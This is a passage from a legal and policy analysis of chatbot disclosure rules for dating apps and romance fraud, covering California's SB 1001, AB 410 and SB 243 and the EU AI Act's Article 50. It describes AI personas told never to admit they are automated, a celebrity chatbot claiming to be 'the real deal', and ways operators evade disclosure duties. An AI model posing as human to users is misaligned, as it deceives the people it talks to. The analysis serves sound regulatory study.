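Reach and detection matter only for operators who would rather not comply, and for them all five premises have to hold. If each premise held in 80 per cent of these operators' chats, independently of the others, the rule would protect about a third of the people they chat with (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The premises probably tend to fail together, though, since a group that the law can't reach is also hard to investigate. The share of people protected would then be higher than a third, but those left out would be facing the worst operators.

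### Which chats the rule covers

The clearest gap in coverage is Case A, where a rule about bots doesn't apply because a worker approves every message. Lawmakers could extend the duty to disclose to any message that AI drafted, but it would then also bind daters who only had AI correct their spelling. Most profiles would soon carry the label, so it wouldn't help people decide whom to trust.

A rule could instead depend on whether a real prospective partner is behind the account, much as the definition of "engager profile" in the Ashley Madison order does. That would cover Case C and arguably Case A, but an ordinary dater's unattended assistant (Case D) would need a separate clause. However, such a rule mostly addresses fake people, and fraud law already forbids what the compound does. For the target in Case A, learning that ChatGPT polished the messages would also matter less than learning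 that the prospective partner was fake.

### Fraudsters who will not comply

People who already risk prison for theft won't obey a rule about labelling chatbots, and many of them work from places where American and European regulators can't arrest anyone. On this view, the rule burdens honest companies without stopping criminals. The rule's defenders have three replies, some stronger than others.

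One way a disclosure rule can protect people is by adding liability that is easier to prove. To prove fraud, a prosecutor generally has to show that someone meant to cheat the victim. To prove a breach of a simple disclosure rule, the prosecutor only has to show that software was chatting and nobody said so. Both facts exist in the first week, long before any money moves. This does little about a syndicate boss in Cambodia whom nobody can arrest, but it does more in Case C, where customers may not think of themselves as victims of fraud.

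A disclosure rule could also work through the businesses that fraudsters depend on, such as app distributors, payment companies, resellers of model access and vendors of chat software. If a regulator can point to a clear breach, it has a basis for telling these companies to stop serving the operator, even when the operator is out of reach. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, gives this some support. It found that a small group of users connects the stages of the trade and produces most of the useful material, and that generative AI has spread through the same group. If romance fraud is organised similarly, pressure on a few suppliers could disrupt much of it. But the study locates the weak point in the people who connect the stages, not in their tools, so a rule aimed at software vendors helps only if the vendors are among those people.

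The strongest reply concerns operators who are neither fraud gangs nor honest. A dating company that adds a few AI "members" to keep new customers interested may justify this as marketing, as may the maker of a wingman app that starts sending messages automatically. These businesses have names, bank accounts and lawyers, as JDI Dating and Ashley Madison's owners did, and many would stop if the law plainly forbade the practice. A clear rule would shrink the grey market and simplify enforcement, because a platform could remove any unlabelled bot without first working out whether its operator meant harm.

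### Finding breaches

Recipients usually can't tell an AI's messages from a person's, and the chats are private, so a regulator needs evidence beyond the text. That evidence can come from the operator's account with a model provider or its own server, the instructions it writes for its personas, and any workers who know which personas are AI. Any of the gig workers on the Chinese studio's apps could have told a regulator that they worked alongside AI personas.

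Investigators don't have to find every breach if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company makes $250,000 by hiding its bots, or $10 from each of 25,000 customers. If regulators catch one in twenty companies that do this, the fine has to exceed $5 million to make hiding the bots unprofitable on average. A $50,000 fine would be a small running cost. Fines deter only companies that can pay them, which excludes most of the groups in Cases A and B.

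### Before the harm

Disclosure must come early because some of the harm in courtship is gradual, as a person gets attached and stops seeing other people. A notice on day thirty comes too late to prevent that, and if a rule requires disclosure only when someone asks, a person who never asks may never be told. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) reports a similar effect of timing in a simulated data market. Record sharing and identity checks reduced the number of dishonest sellers, but only checks made before the trade limited the damage from each fraud. Each fraud had 1.2 victims on average with all the safeguards in place, and 3.0 without the advance check. A dating app that bans a bot after complaints is like the market without the advance check, because by then the bot may have been chatting with hundreds of people.

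A notice with the first message avoids most of this. Even a late notice may come before the largest loss, since romance-baiting scammers spend weeks building trust before they mention investing. The difficulty is that the conversation moves to another app. In Case B, the dating app might label a persona as AI on the first day, but once the target moves to WhatsApp, they are chatting with an unlabelled number, and eventually with a human, who needs no label.

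### Whether knowing changes anything

Some people will read the notice and carry on. Vera knows that Theodore is a customised Claude and loves him anyway. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) makes the broader objection that defences should protect the moment of decision instead of helping people recognise synthetic media. For romance fraud, that would mean stopping or delaying the payment, which works equally well whether a model or a captive wrote the messages.

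Research on labels for posts and articles gives mixed support for disclosure. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made a representative sample of British adults rate content as less accurate, but had few wider effects. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Wittenberg and colleagues comparing labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both lowered belief in misleading posts, but a label stating only that AI made the post did little to reduce people's desire to engage with it. A dating notice might therefore work better if it also told users what to expect, for example "This is an AI, and no one will meet you."

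A notice can protect a target without ending the chat. Under truth-default theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people believe others until something makes them suspicious enough to stop. A notice can raise that suspicion, and even a target who is only suspicious may ask for a video call or mention the investment to a friend. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, some presented as AI-written. Presenting a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Users of a mainstream dating app expect mostly real people and some fakes, so a label there should lower trust in a profile.

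### What a missing label comes to mean

A rule that gets most bots to disclose also changes how people see accounts without a label. Suppose a dating app has 100 accounts, 20 of them run by AI. With no rule, a user who picks an account at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting a bot. If a rule gets 15 of the 20 to disclose, 5 of the 85 unlabelled accounts are still run by AI, so a user who picks one of those at random has about a 6 per cent chance of getting a bot. Users meet far fewer hidden bots, but they trust each one more because it has no label.

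That extra trust could be reasonable if users were worried only about AI. But for fraud, it matters which bots disclosed. Suppose the 15 disclosed bots belong to dating companies and ordinary daters, and the 5 undisclosed bots belong to a fraud group.

| | No rule | 15 bots disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts without a label | 100 | 85 |
| Chance that one of them is AI | 20% | 5.9% |
| Chance that one of them is a fraud group's bot | 5% | 5.9% |

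The chance of meeting an AI has fallen by more than two thirds, but the chance of meeting the fraud group's bot has risen slightly. Someone who avoids labelled profiles and still chats with 20 matches will meet 1.2 of the group's bots on average, up from 1. The rule instead benefits people who no longer buy credits to write to software.

People also tend to infer too much from a missing label. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect: when warnings appear on some items, readers assume that the rest have passed a check. The effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. In a survey of 1,354 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images in news posts reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images but increased belief in false claims that came with human-made ones. Participants also became more hesitant about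 true claims with labelled AI images. On a dating site, similar effects would make a compound worker with stolen photographs more credible and a sincere man who used a model to translate his messages less credible.

Greater trust can in turn make fraud more profitable. *When Trust Attracts Fraud* (2026), a short theoretical paper on sellers and signals in markets by the economists Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, opens with the sentence "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification," as quoted by SmarterArticles. The paper isn't about dating, but invented numbers show how the same mechanism could work there. If a target has a 20 per cent chance each week of making a check that exposes the fraud, about 26 per cent of six-week courtships survive to the request for money. If a missing label reassures people enough to halve that weekly chance, about 53 per cent survive. The fraud group's income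 per target roughly doubles while its costs stay the same, so schemes that used to lose money become profitable and more groups join in.

Some evidence suggests that confident people check less. SmarterArticles cites a 2023 survey of 2,000 British adults in which 91 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 were confident they could spot a fake request for personal information, but only 27 per cent always took steps to check an unexpected contact, compared with more than 60 per cent of people over 55. Other differences between the age groups may explain this gap. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulates service agents with AI customers who start with high, medium or low trust, but the simulation is programmed so that trust controls how readily the customers check. It can be used to explore the effects of that link, but it can't establish that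 people behave that way.

Compliance determines whether the lost caution outweighs the benefit. If all 20 bots had been equally dangerous and 15 disclosed, the 5 still hidden would have to become more than four times as successful before total harm rose. If only 2 disclosed, a rise of just over 11 per cent in the success of the other 18 would cancel the benefit. The worst combination is therefore a rule that everyone has heard of but few operators follow, because users relax as though every bot were labelled.

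Making accounts easier to check should usually help, but Gao and Ma (2026) found an exception in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*. They model a company that recommends a product to customers who can spend attention to check it. If the company can't commit to a policy, easier checking never increases false recommendations. If it can, easier checking sometimes does, for example when some customers are sophisticated and others naive. The company weighs the profit from misleading customers who would follow it anyway against the need to stay credible with those who are wavering, and easier checking can shift that balance toward misleading them. A dating app that both recommends matches and profits from hopeful customers is in a similar position.

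Platforms could also give badges to verified humans instead of labeling bots, so that a missing badge would be a reason for caution. Account holders would have to prove they are human, which would catch many personas that no person is operating. This would help much less in Case A, because a compound can supply a real person for the camera check, and the badge would then make the profile seem trustworthy throughout the courtship.

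## California's bot disclosure law

California's bot law was the first of its kind in the United States, and it predates chatbots that could carry on a romance with a stranger for a week. State Senator Bob Hertzberg proposed it in March 2018 as Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), with social media in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis of the first draft, discusses bots that spread political messages before the 2016 election and Devumi, a company that sold more than 200 million Twitter followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. The law took effect on 1 July 2019 as sections 17940 to 17943 of the Business and Professions Code.

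### What the law forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its "artificial identity". The law applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable.

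Under the law, an account is a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts "are not the result of a person". The law gives no figure for "substantially all". In ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), the lawyer Richard Schwartz thought a customer-service account might fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after a few exchanges. An operator could therefore try to avoid the law by having people send a fair number of the messages. On the dating apps that Anthropic described, some workers tapped one of three suggested replies, and Claude answered if they didn't. If workers sent 40 of every 100 messages this way and the other 60 went out automatically, it would be hard to call the account a bot, even though the model wrote all 100.

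The law defines "online" as on a public-facing website or application. That probably includes private chats on a dating app or WhatsApp, since anyone can join those services, but it may not include a "wrong number" message sent as an ordinary text.

The condition about content is the strangest. Suppose a dating company's AI persona poses as a member and truthfully tells a customer that subscriptions are half price this week. The customer is wrong about who is writing, but the offer is real, so the company could argue that it deceived nobody about the content.

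These requirements weaken the best argument for a disclosure rule, which is that a breach should be easier to prove than fraud. Schwartz noted that conduct breaking this law would probably also support a claim for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. The main extra step in those claims is showing that the victim reasonably relied on the lie. Under SB 1001, a prosecutor does not have to show reliance or wait for someone to lose money, but must still prove what the operator intended.

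Lawyers disagree about how direct the link to a sale must be. Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, report that people generally read the law as covering any customer-service bot. The law firm Proskauer thought the law would presumably not cover a bot answering questions about an old order unless the bot also offered to find a matching outfit. A persona on an app that charges for messages is covered under either reading, because the customer has to pay to keep talking.

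Disclosure must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" people that the account is a bot. Early drafts required larger or contrasting type and, for video, a notice lasting at least four seconds. The final law leaves "clear and conspicuous" undefined, as Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes, though the FTC has published guidance on the phrase. Schwartz expected a label in the account's name or biography to be enough. JDI Dating's unexplained "v" inside a "C" would surely fail. The law doesn't require a reminder when a chat moves to another app.

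### The threshold of ten million visitors

Many summaries, including Schwartz's article, say the law covers only bots on platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States. Schwartz's article concludes that bots on retail websites are unaffected. If that were right, the law would not cover any of Case C, in which a company runs AI personas on its own dating app. The Chinese studio's apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, far below 10 million a month.

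The text doesn't support this reading. The figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses in only one other place, the exemption for "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts. The duty applies to any bot "online", a separate term with no minimum size. The law firm Perkins Coie also read the threshold as part of the exemption.

The drafts point in the same direction, since none of them limited the duty on the person using the bot by the size of the platform. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), a record of the bill kept by a nonprofit news organisation, shows that the first version had a threshold of 50 million, which applied to a separate duty on large platforms to investigate reports of bots within 72 hours. In May 2018 lawmakers dropped the threshold but kept that duty. In June they dropped the duty too, and redefined a bot as an account "on an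 online platform" of any size. In August they took those words out of the definition and added the 10 million figure.

The exemption is less clear, because it could cover only companies that supply services to a platform, or the platform as well. A very large dating company that ran its own fake members might try to claim it, but a court would probably treat the company as a person using a bot. The question doesn't arise for the studio, because its apps were too small.

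### The law and the four cases

| | A: compound worker | B: fraud group on a dating app | C: company's own app | D: ordinary dater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the account a bot? | No, a worker sends each message | Yes, until people take over | Yes for the personas, no for the gig workers | Only if an assistant runs nearly all of it |
| Intent to mislead about artificial identity? | Unlikely, since a person is there | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the assistant chats unattended and hides it |
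| Deception to encourage a sale? | Arguably | Depends on the story | Yes, of message credits | No |
| Does the law reach it? | No | In part | Yes | No |

In Case B, whether the law applies depends on what the fraudsters eventually ask for. If the persona leads a target towards a fake trading platform, a prosecutor can argue that the platform was a service and the courtship a way of selling it, though a defence lawyer would reply that investments are neither goods nor services. If the persona instead asks for money for a hospital bill, the target isn't buying anything, so this older form of romance fraud seems to fall outside the law, even though the bot has told the same lies. Fraud law covers both versions and carries heavier penalties, so the gap matters mostly in the early weeks, before anyone has asked for money.

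Case C fits the law best. The personas' instructions never to admit they were automated are good evidence of intent, and so is the studio's record of which customers had begun to suspect a bot. The studio had advertised real people, which weakens any defense that customers paid for conversation and got it. A persona that talks about meeting for dinner also deceives the customer about the content of the conversation as well as about being a bot.

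The law does not cover Case D because courtship is not a commercial transaction. A dater whose assistant chats with thirty matches overnight wants a date, and his matches buy nothing. The company that provides the assistant is selling to him, and he knows what he is buying.

### Seven years without a known case

SB 1001 sets no penalty and doesn't specify who can enforce it. Schwartz doubted that a deceived person could sue under it directly. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), which concerned a different law, the California Supreme Court looked for signs that lawmakers had intended to allow private lawsuits. The legislative history of SB 1001 contains no such signs.

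The usual route for enforcing the bot law is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", so a business that breaks the bot law also breaks this one. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue, and Perkins Coie put the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. If 2,000 of the studio's customers were Californians, roughly what the state's population would suggest, and a court counted each as one violation, the penalty could reach $5 million.

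Private individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, and they can recover essentially just the money. A customer who spent $40 on credits would have little reason to hire a lawyer unless thousands of others joined in.

There seem to be no publicly known lawsuits, settlements or attorney general actions under SB 1001. *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits* (2026), a page where the law firm The Lyon Firm seeks clients with this kind of complaint, lists none. Prosecutors usually announce their settlements, so the lack of announcements is fairly good evidence that they haven't used the law much. Private claims are harder to rule out, since a company may settle quietly after a lawyer's letter.

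The lack of cases is little evidence of whether companies comply. A company that labelled its chatbot in 2019 on its lawyers' advice would not appear in court records, nor would one that hid its bot well. Lawmakers also planned for little investigation. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected enforcement to cost the state Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year. Without a case, no judge has had to decide what "substantially all" means or whether a fake investment is a service, so a prosecutor bringing the first case would face that uncertainty.

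Lawyers have found other grounds for suing over AI. Eliza Taylor telephoned Domino's to order pizza and reached an AI assistant supplied by ConverseNow. She sued ConverseNow under California's law against wiretapping and secret recording, and in August 2025 a federal court let the case proceed, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025). A telephone call probably isn't "online", so the bot law would not have helped her, but The Lyon Firm describes a wave of similar claims about website chatbots.

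The attorney general's office has also been preparing for more AI cases. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A year later, the office sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit concerns cybersecurity incidents, not hidden bots, but it suggests that the office is willing to take on large AI companies.

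### The attempt to widen the duty

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced a bill, AB 410, that would have removed most of these obstacles. Its final text, in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), kept the 2018 prohibition and added a duty for anyone who uses a bot to "autonomously communicate" with another person. The bot would have to disclose that it was a bot in its first communication, answer truthfully if asked, and not try to mislead anyone about it. This duty would apply regardless of intent or whether a sale was involved. Public prosecutors could seek an injunction or a penalty of $1,000 per violation, and the bill would remove the exemption for service providers.

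AB 410's duty to answer truthfully went beyond labelling. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), quotes WIRED's account of testing Meta's celebrity chatbots. A line under each character's name disclosed that it was an AI, but when WIRED questioned the character based on the chef Roy Choi, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The label might have been enough under the 2018 law, but the reply would have violated AB 410.

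AB 410 would have covered Case B from the first message, regardless of what the fraudsters meant to sell. It would also have covered a dater whose assistant chats unattended, provided the assistant wrote substantially all of the account's messages. If a court counted each match as a violation, thirty matches in one night could cost him $30,000, which seems excessive for such a minor wrong. The Chinese studio might pay less per customer under AB 410 than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but a prosecutor would have much less to prove.

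The March 2025 version of the bill might have covered Case A, but the April version did not. The March version counted an automated account as a bot if its posts were substantially all "the result of generative artificial intelligence". A prosecutor could have tried to apply that to a worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies all day, although the word "automated" would have been a problem. The April changes, shown in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), limited the duty to disclose to people who use a bot "autonomously", so a worker who reads and sends each draft would have had no such duty.

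The bill had few declared opponents. Microsoft supported it, the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0. It went next to the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose staff warned that new penalties could bring more cases to courts that cost about $10,500 a day to run. The committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of bills waiting for a decision on cost, and held it there on 29 August 2025. CalMatters still listed that as the last action in November 2026. The two-year legislative session ended that month, so AB 410 died without a vote of the full Senate.

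According to an Assembly analysis of AB 410, "bad actors" would probably not disclose their bots, but disclosure by everyone else would teach consumers how common bots are and make them more vigilant. In research on missing labels, however, readers tend to trust whatever carries no warning, so labels could make people less wary of undisclosed bots. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether people hear about the law or only notice the labels.

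### Free speech and the limits of the 2018 law

The sale-or-vote condition, which leaves out Case D and part of Case B, entered SB 1001 largely because of the First Amendment. Hertzberg's original draft covered any bot used "with the intention of misleading". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill and pointed out that people use bots for poetry, parody and political speech. An Assembly analysis agreed that even if bots have no speech rights of their own, the people who speak through them do. Those people also have rights to speak anonymously and not to speak, which a compulsory notice restricts.

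In June 2018 lawmakers therefore narrowed the bill to deception meant to promote a sale or influence a vote. American courts protect commercial speech less than other kinds, and fraudulent commercial speech hardly at all, so the narrower law was more likely to survive a court challenge, according to the analysis. No reported case seems to have tested this, and nobody has much reason to challenge a law that isn't enforced.

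A disclosure law written for dating would be easier to defend in court if it applied to companies rather than private users. A company made to state that its paid "members" are software would only have to give a short factual notice about a product. Requiring a man to tell a woman that a chatbot helped with his love letter would regulate private conversation, and a court would want a much stronger reason for that.

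Two disputes over other California laws suggest how opponents might argue against SB 1001. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has asked a federal court to block mandatory mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state can't force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. The social network X challenged a law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content, and in 2025 a federal court struck down much of it because it conflicted with federal law, according to Pillsbury. That ruling is a greater threat to laws that make platforms label their users' posts than to SB 1001, which puts the duty on whoever runs the bot. The federal government is also trying to limit state regulation of AI, which could affect either kind of law.

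### Companion chatbots, help lines and pictures

While AB 410 was stuck, California passed SB 243, which may do more for Case C. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law regulates companion chatbots, which National Law Review summarises as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial.

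Lawmakers had apps like Vera's in mind, where the customer knows that her companion is an AI. Read literally, though, the definition also covers the studio's personas. Only the studio would have to give this notice, because Vera already knows. A court could tell the two apart by the advertisements, which the model was never given.

A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. That makes a lawsuit worth bringing for the customer who spent $40. He wouldn't have to prove intent or a sale, but he would still have to find out who ran the studio. The other cases fit SB 243 poorly. A mainstream dating app in Case B doesn't offer the fraud group's personas as its own product, and the user of a dating assistant in Case D is the dater, who isn't misled.

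Much of the rest of SB 243 protects children, including a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The most substantial amendments of 2026 also protect children. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists age verification and independent child safety audits among them. These rules hardly affect adult dating.

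In September 2026 Newsom also signed AB 1609, a customer service bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. A dating company of that size would have to disclose a chatbot on its help line but would have no new duty regarding dating profiles.

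The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to images, video and audio but not to text. Mayer Brown (2025) describes its two kinds of disclosure, "latent" marks that software can read and "manifest" ones that people can see. A later law, AB 853, moved the deadline for these disclosures to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. The act could eventually help a dating app identify AI-generated profile photos, if the marks survive, but it can't show who wrote the messages.

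### Other states

Other states have also mostly tied disclosure to commerce. According to The Lyon Firm's summary, Maine and New Jersey require it at the start of any bot interaction that involves selling or advertising merchandise. Those laws would cover Case C if message credits count as merchandise, but they would not cover Case D. Utah requires disclosure at the start of a "high-risk" consumer interaction with generative AI. A conversation in which a persona gives investment advice might qualify, but one limited to flirting probably wouldn't.

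Washington's law is closer to SB 243. It covers companion chatbots, requires repeated notices during the conversation (every hour for minors), and lets users sue. Repeated notices would suit a courtship better than a single one, because someone who read a label on the first day may need a reminder by the fifth week, when the chat turns to money.

None of these states has a known case against an undisclosed dating bot either. The most prominent state action so far came in January 2026, when Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, a company that offered chatbot characters, for deceptive practices involving undisclosed risks, particularly to children. The suit relied on Kentucky's general consumer protection law, much as the FTC had relied on a general ban on deception in its cases against JDI Dating and Ashley Madison.

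## The EU AI Act's transparency duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats a hidden chatbot mainly as a product design flaw. Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places its main duties on whoever makes the AI system. It applies whatever the bot's purpose, whereas California's law depends on the intent of the person using the bot.

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers, though one company can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity.

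Providers have two duties under Article 50. They must design systems that talk directly to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. They must also mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, in a form that software can read. Deployers must label deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. (Deployers' duties on emotion recognition and biometric sorting hardly affect dating chats.)

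In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers whose systems were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. They got no extra time for the duty to tell people that they are chatting with an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, are the fullest explanation of these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act, so those authorities will probably follow them.

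### What counts as notice

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, for example "You are interacting with an AI system" in the chat window. The Commission says none of these is enough by itself: a clause in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. A line in a dating app's terms admitting that some profiles are automated would therefore not be enough by itself.

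The Commission expects more disclosure where the risks are greater, and considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary when people may form an emotional attachment to the system or when the subject is something like financial advice. Romance-baiting involves both. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. AB 410, the failed California bill, would also have required a truthful answer. These details come from the guidelines, but Article 50 itself requires only clear notice by the first interaction, so a company could dispute the reminders in court.

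Providers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the system is an AI, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, as covering only cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. A human profile picture or a personal style of conversation makes the AI less obvious. Providers also can't rely on the exception if the system is open to the general public, including elderly people and others who may find an AI harder to recognise.

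A dating persona with a face, a job and a favourite restaurant clearly doesn't qualify for the exemption for obvious AI. Neither does a companion app that people use knowingly. Even if a particular user knows the companion is an AI, the provider of an app that anyone can sign up for should still give notice and probably repeat it.

### A worker between the model and the target

Case A depends on the word "directly". The duty to give notice covers only systems intended to interact directly with people, and the Commission excludes cases in which another person passes on what the AI wrote, such as when customer service staff use an AI tool to help them reply. A compound worker who pastes a target's message into ChatGPT and sends back the draft is doing the same for this purpose, because ChatGPT interacts with the worker, who knows it is an AI.

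To prevent one abuse of this exclusion, the Commission says a company can't avoid the duty merely because a human could step in or review the messages. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI replies unless people, as the main partners in the conversation, have "properly reviewed and sent" them.

On the dating apps where workers tapped one of three suggested replies, the notice was clearly required when a worker didn't tap and Claude answered automatically, at least for customers in the EU after 2 August. When the worker did tap, whether the notice was required depends on how much attention counts as proper review. Choosing a line in two seconds is hardly a review, though a company would argue that the worker read all three. In an honest service the distinction would soon stop mattering, because a customer who has seen one message labelled as AI will wonder whether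 the others were AI too.

A similar argument against a scam compound would run into the wording of the duty, which falls on the provider of a system *intended* to interact with the person who needs the notice. A regulator could argue that a worker who has a hundred open chats and copies every draft unread is little more than a relay, so the target is in substance talking to the model. But OpenAI intends ChatGPT to interact with whoever types into it. Nobody in this chain has built a system meant to talk to the target, so nobody has breached the duty to design a notice into one.

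This would change if the compound adopted software that replies by itself. 007TG advertised automated AI replies in SCRM Champion, the dashboard it sold. The vendor of such a tool would have to build in a notice if the replies went to people in the EU.

The duty to label text doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only published text on matters of public interest. The Commission takes "published" to mean that a fairly large and open-ended number of people can read the text, and it gives private correspondence as an example of unpublished text. A love letter wouldn't concern a matter of public interest even if it were published. The target in Case A is therefore not entitled to any visible notice about the messages.

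### Companies that build on someone else's model

In Cases B and C, one company has usually developed the model and someone else has built the persona. Article 50 applies to AI systems but does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission encourages model developers to help, for instance by making AI interactions identifiable at the model level, but whoever turns the model into a chatbot under their own name is responsible for the notice. For the Chinese studio's dating apps, that would be the studio, not Anthropic.

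The fraud group in Case B is in the same position. It is the provider of an AI system made up of its own software and the model it rents or downloads. Using open-source software doesn't exempt it, because Article 50 also covers open-source systems. A developer that releases only an open-weight model, without a finished chatbot, has no duty under Article 50, so the fraud group may be the only party with one.

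Proving a breach should be much easier than under California's law, because a regulator doesn't have to show intent, a sale or a loss. A persona breaks the rule whether it asks for money for a hospital bill or recommends a trading platform, and the breach occurs with the first unlabelled message.

Case D looks different because the Act exempts people who use AI for "purely personal" purposes. The Commission counts an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money, so an ordinary dater can use this exemption but a lone romance fraudster can't. The exemption covers only the dater's duties as a user, and the maker of his AI assistant must still meet its own duties under the Act.

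The guidelines require an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as managing correspondence) to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with other people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. An assistant that chats with Daniel's matches overnight should therefore introduce itself as an AI writing for him. This duty doesn't apply to an app that suggests messages for Daniel to send, since he is the one talking to his matches.

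This is a sensible place to draw the line because it covers the unattended assistant, which California's law leaves out, without fining individuals for how they date. But the rule is easy to evade. Daniel could tell a general-purpose agent not to introduce itself as an AI, and disclosure would then depend on whether its maker had trained it to refuse. He could also build his own assistant from an open-weight model. That might make him a provider, because the Act's definition includes those who develop a system and put it into service for their own use, and the personal exemption covers only deployers. But the Commission's examples of in-house providers are all organisations, and an authority seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist.

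The notice duty could also hinder people fighting fraud. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes, and the Commission mentions AI undercover agents. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt too, which would probably protect an academic project like the one behind Jason, the invented software engineer. A bank that ran a similar system without legal authorisation would apparently have to make sure the fraudsters were told they were talking to an AI.

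### Marks that follow the text

The duty to mark AI output covers private messages, so it is the one part of Article 50 that applies to what a scam-compound worker sends. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, so a suspicious target could, in principle, run a message through a detector and learn that a model had generated it.

The exceptions cover much of what the compounds use AI for. Providers don't have to mark grammar corrections, light polishing or translations, because these don't substantially change the content, but they do have to mark a rewrite that changes the style or meaning. If a worker writes a message in Chinese and has a model translate it into Spanish, the result needs no mark. It probably needs one if the worker asks the model to make the message sound like an upper-class professional, and it certainly does if the model drafts the whole reply, unless the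 reply is only a word or so long. The exceptions make sense for honest people writing in a second language, but they mean a target can conclude very little from the absence of a mark.

The Act requires the marks to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' tools, but only as far as this is technically feasible, and providers may take cost into account. The Act leaves it to providers to work out whether a mark in text survives copying and rewording.

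The main compliance aid is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It generally asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking and deployers to label deepfakes and certain text, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Signing is voluntary. Authorities will mostly check whether signatories follow the Code, and may count doing so in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must explain how else they comply with the Act and should expect more requests for information. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026).

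The Code doesn't cover the duty that matters most in Cases B and C, which is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers choose their own way of doing this, with the guidelines to help them. A dating company that wants to label its AI members therefore has examples to work from but no approved standard.

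### Swapped faces and invented ones

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI that closely resembles something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and that people would mistake for genuine. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, and it mentions realistic AI-generated personas, although the word taken literally might exclude invented people. A face-swapped video call and a generated face on a dating profile are both deepfakes.

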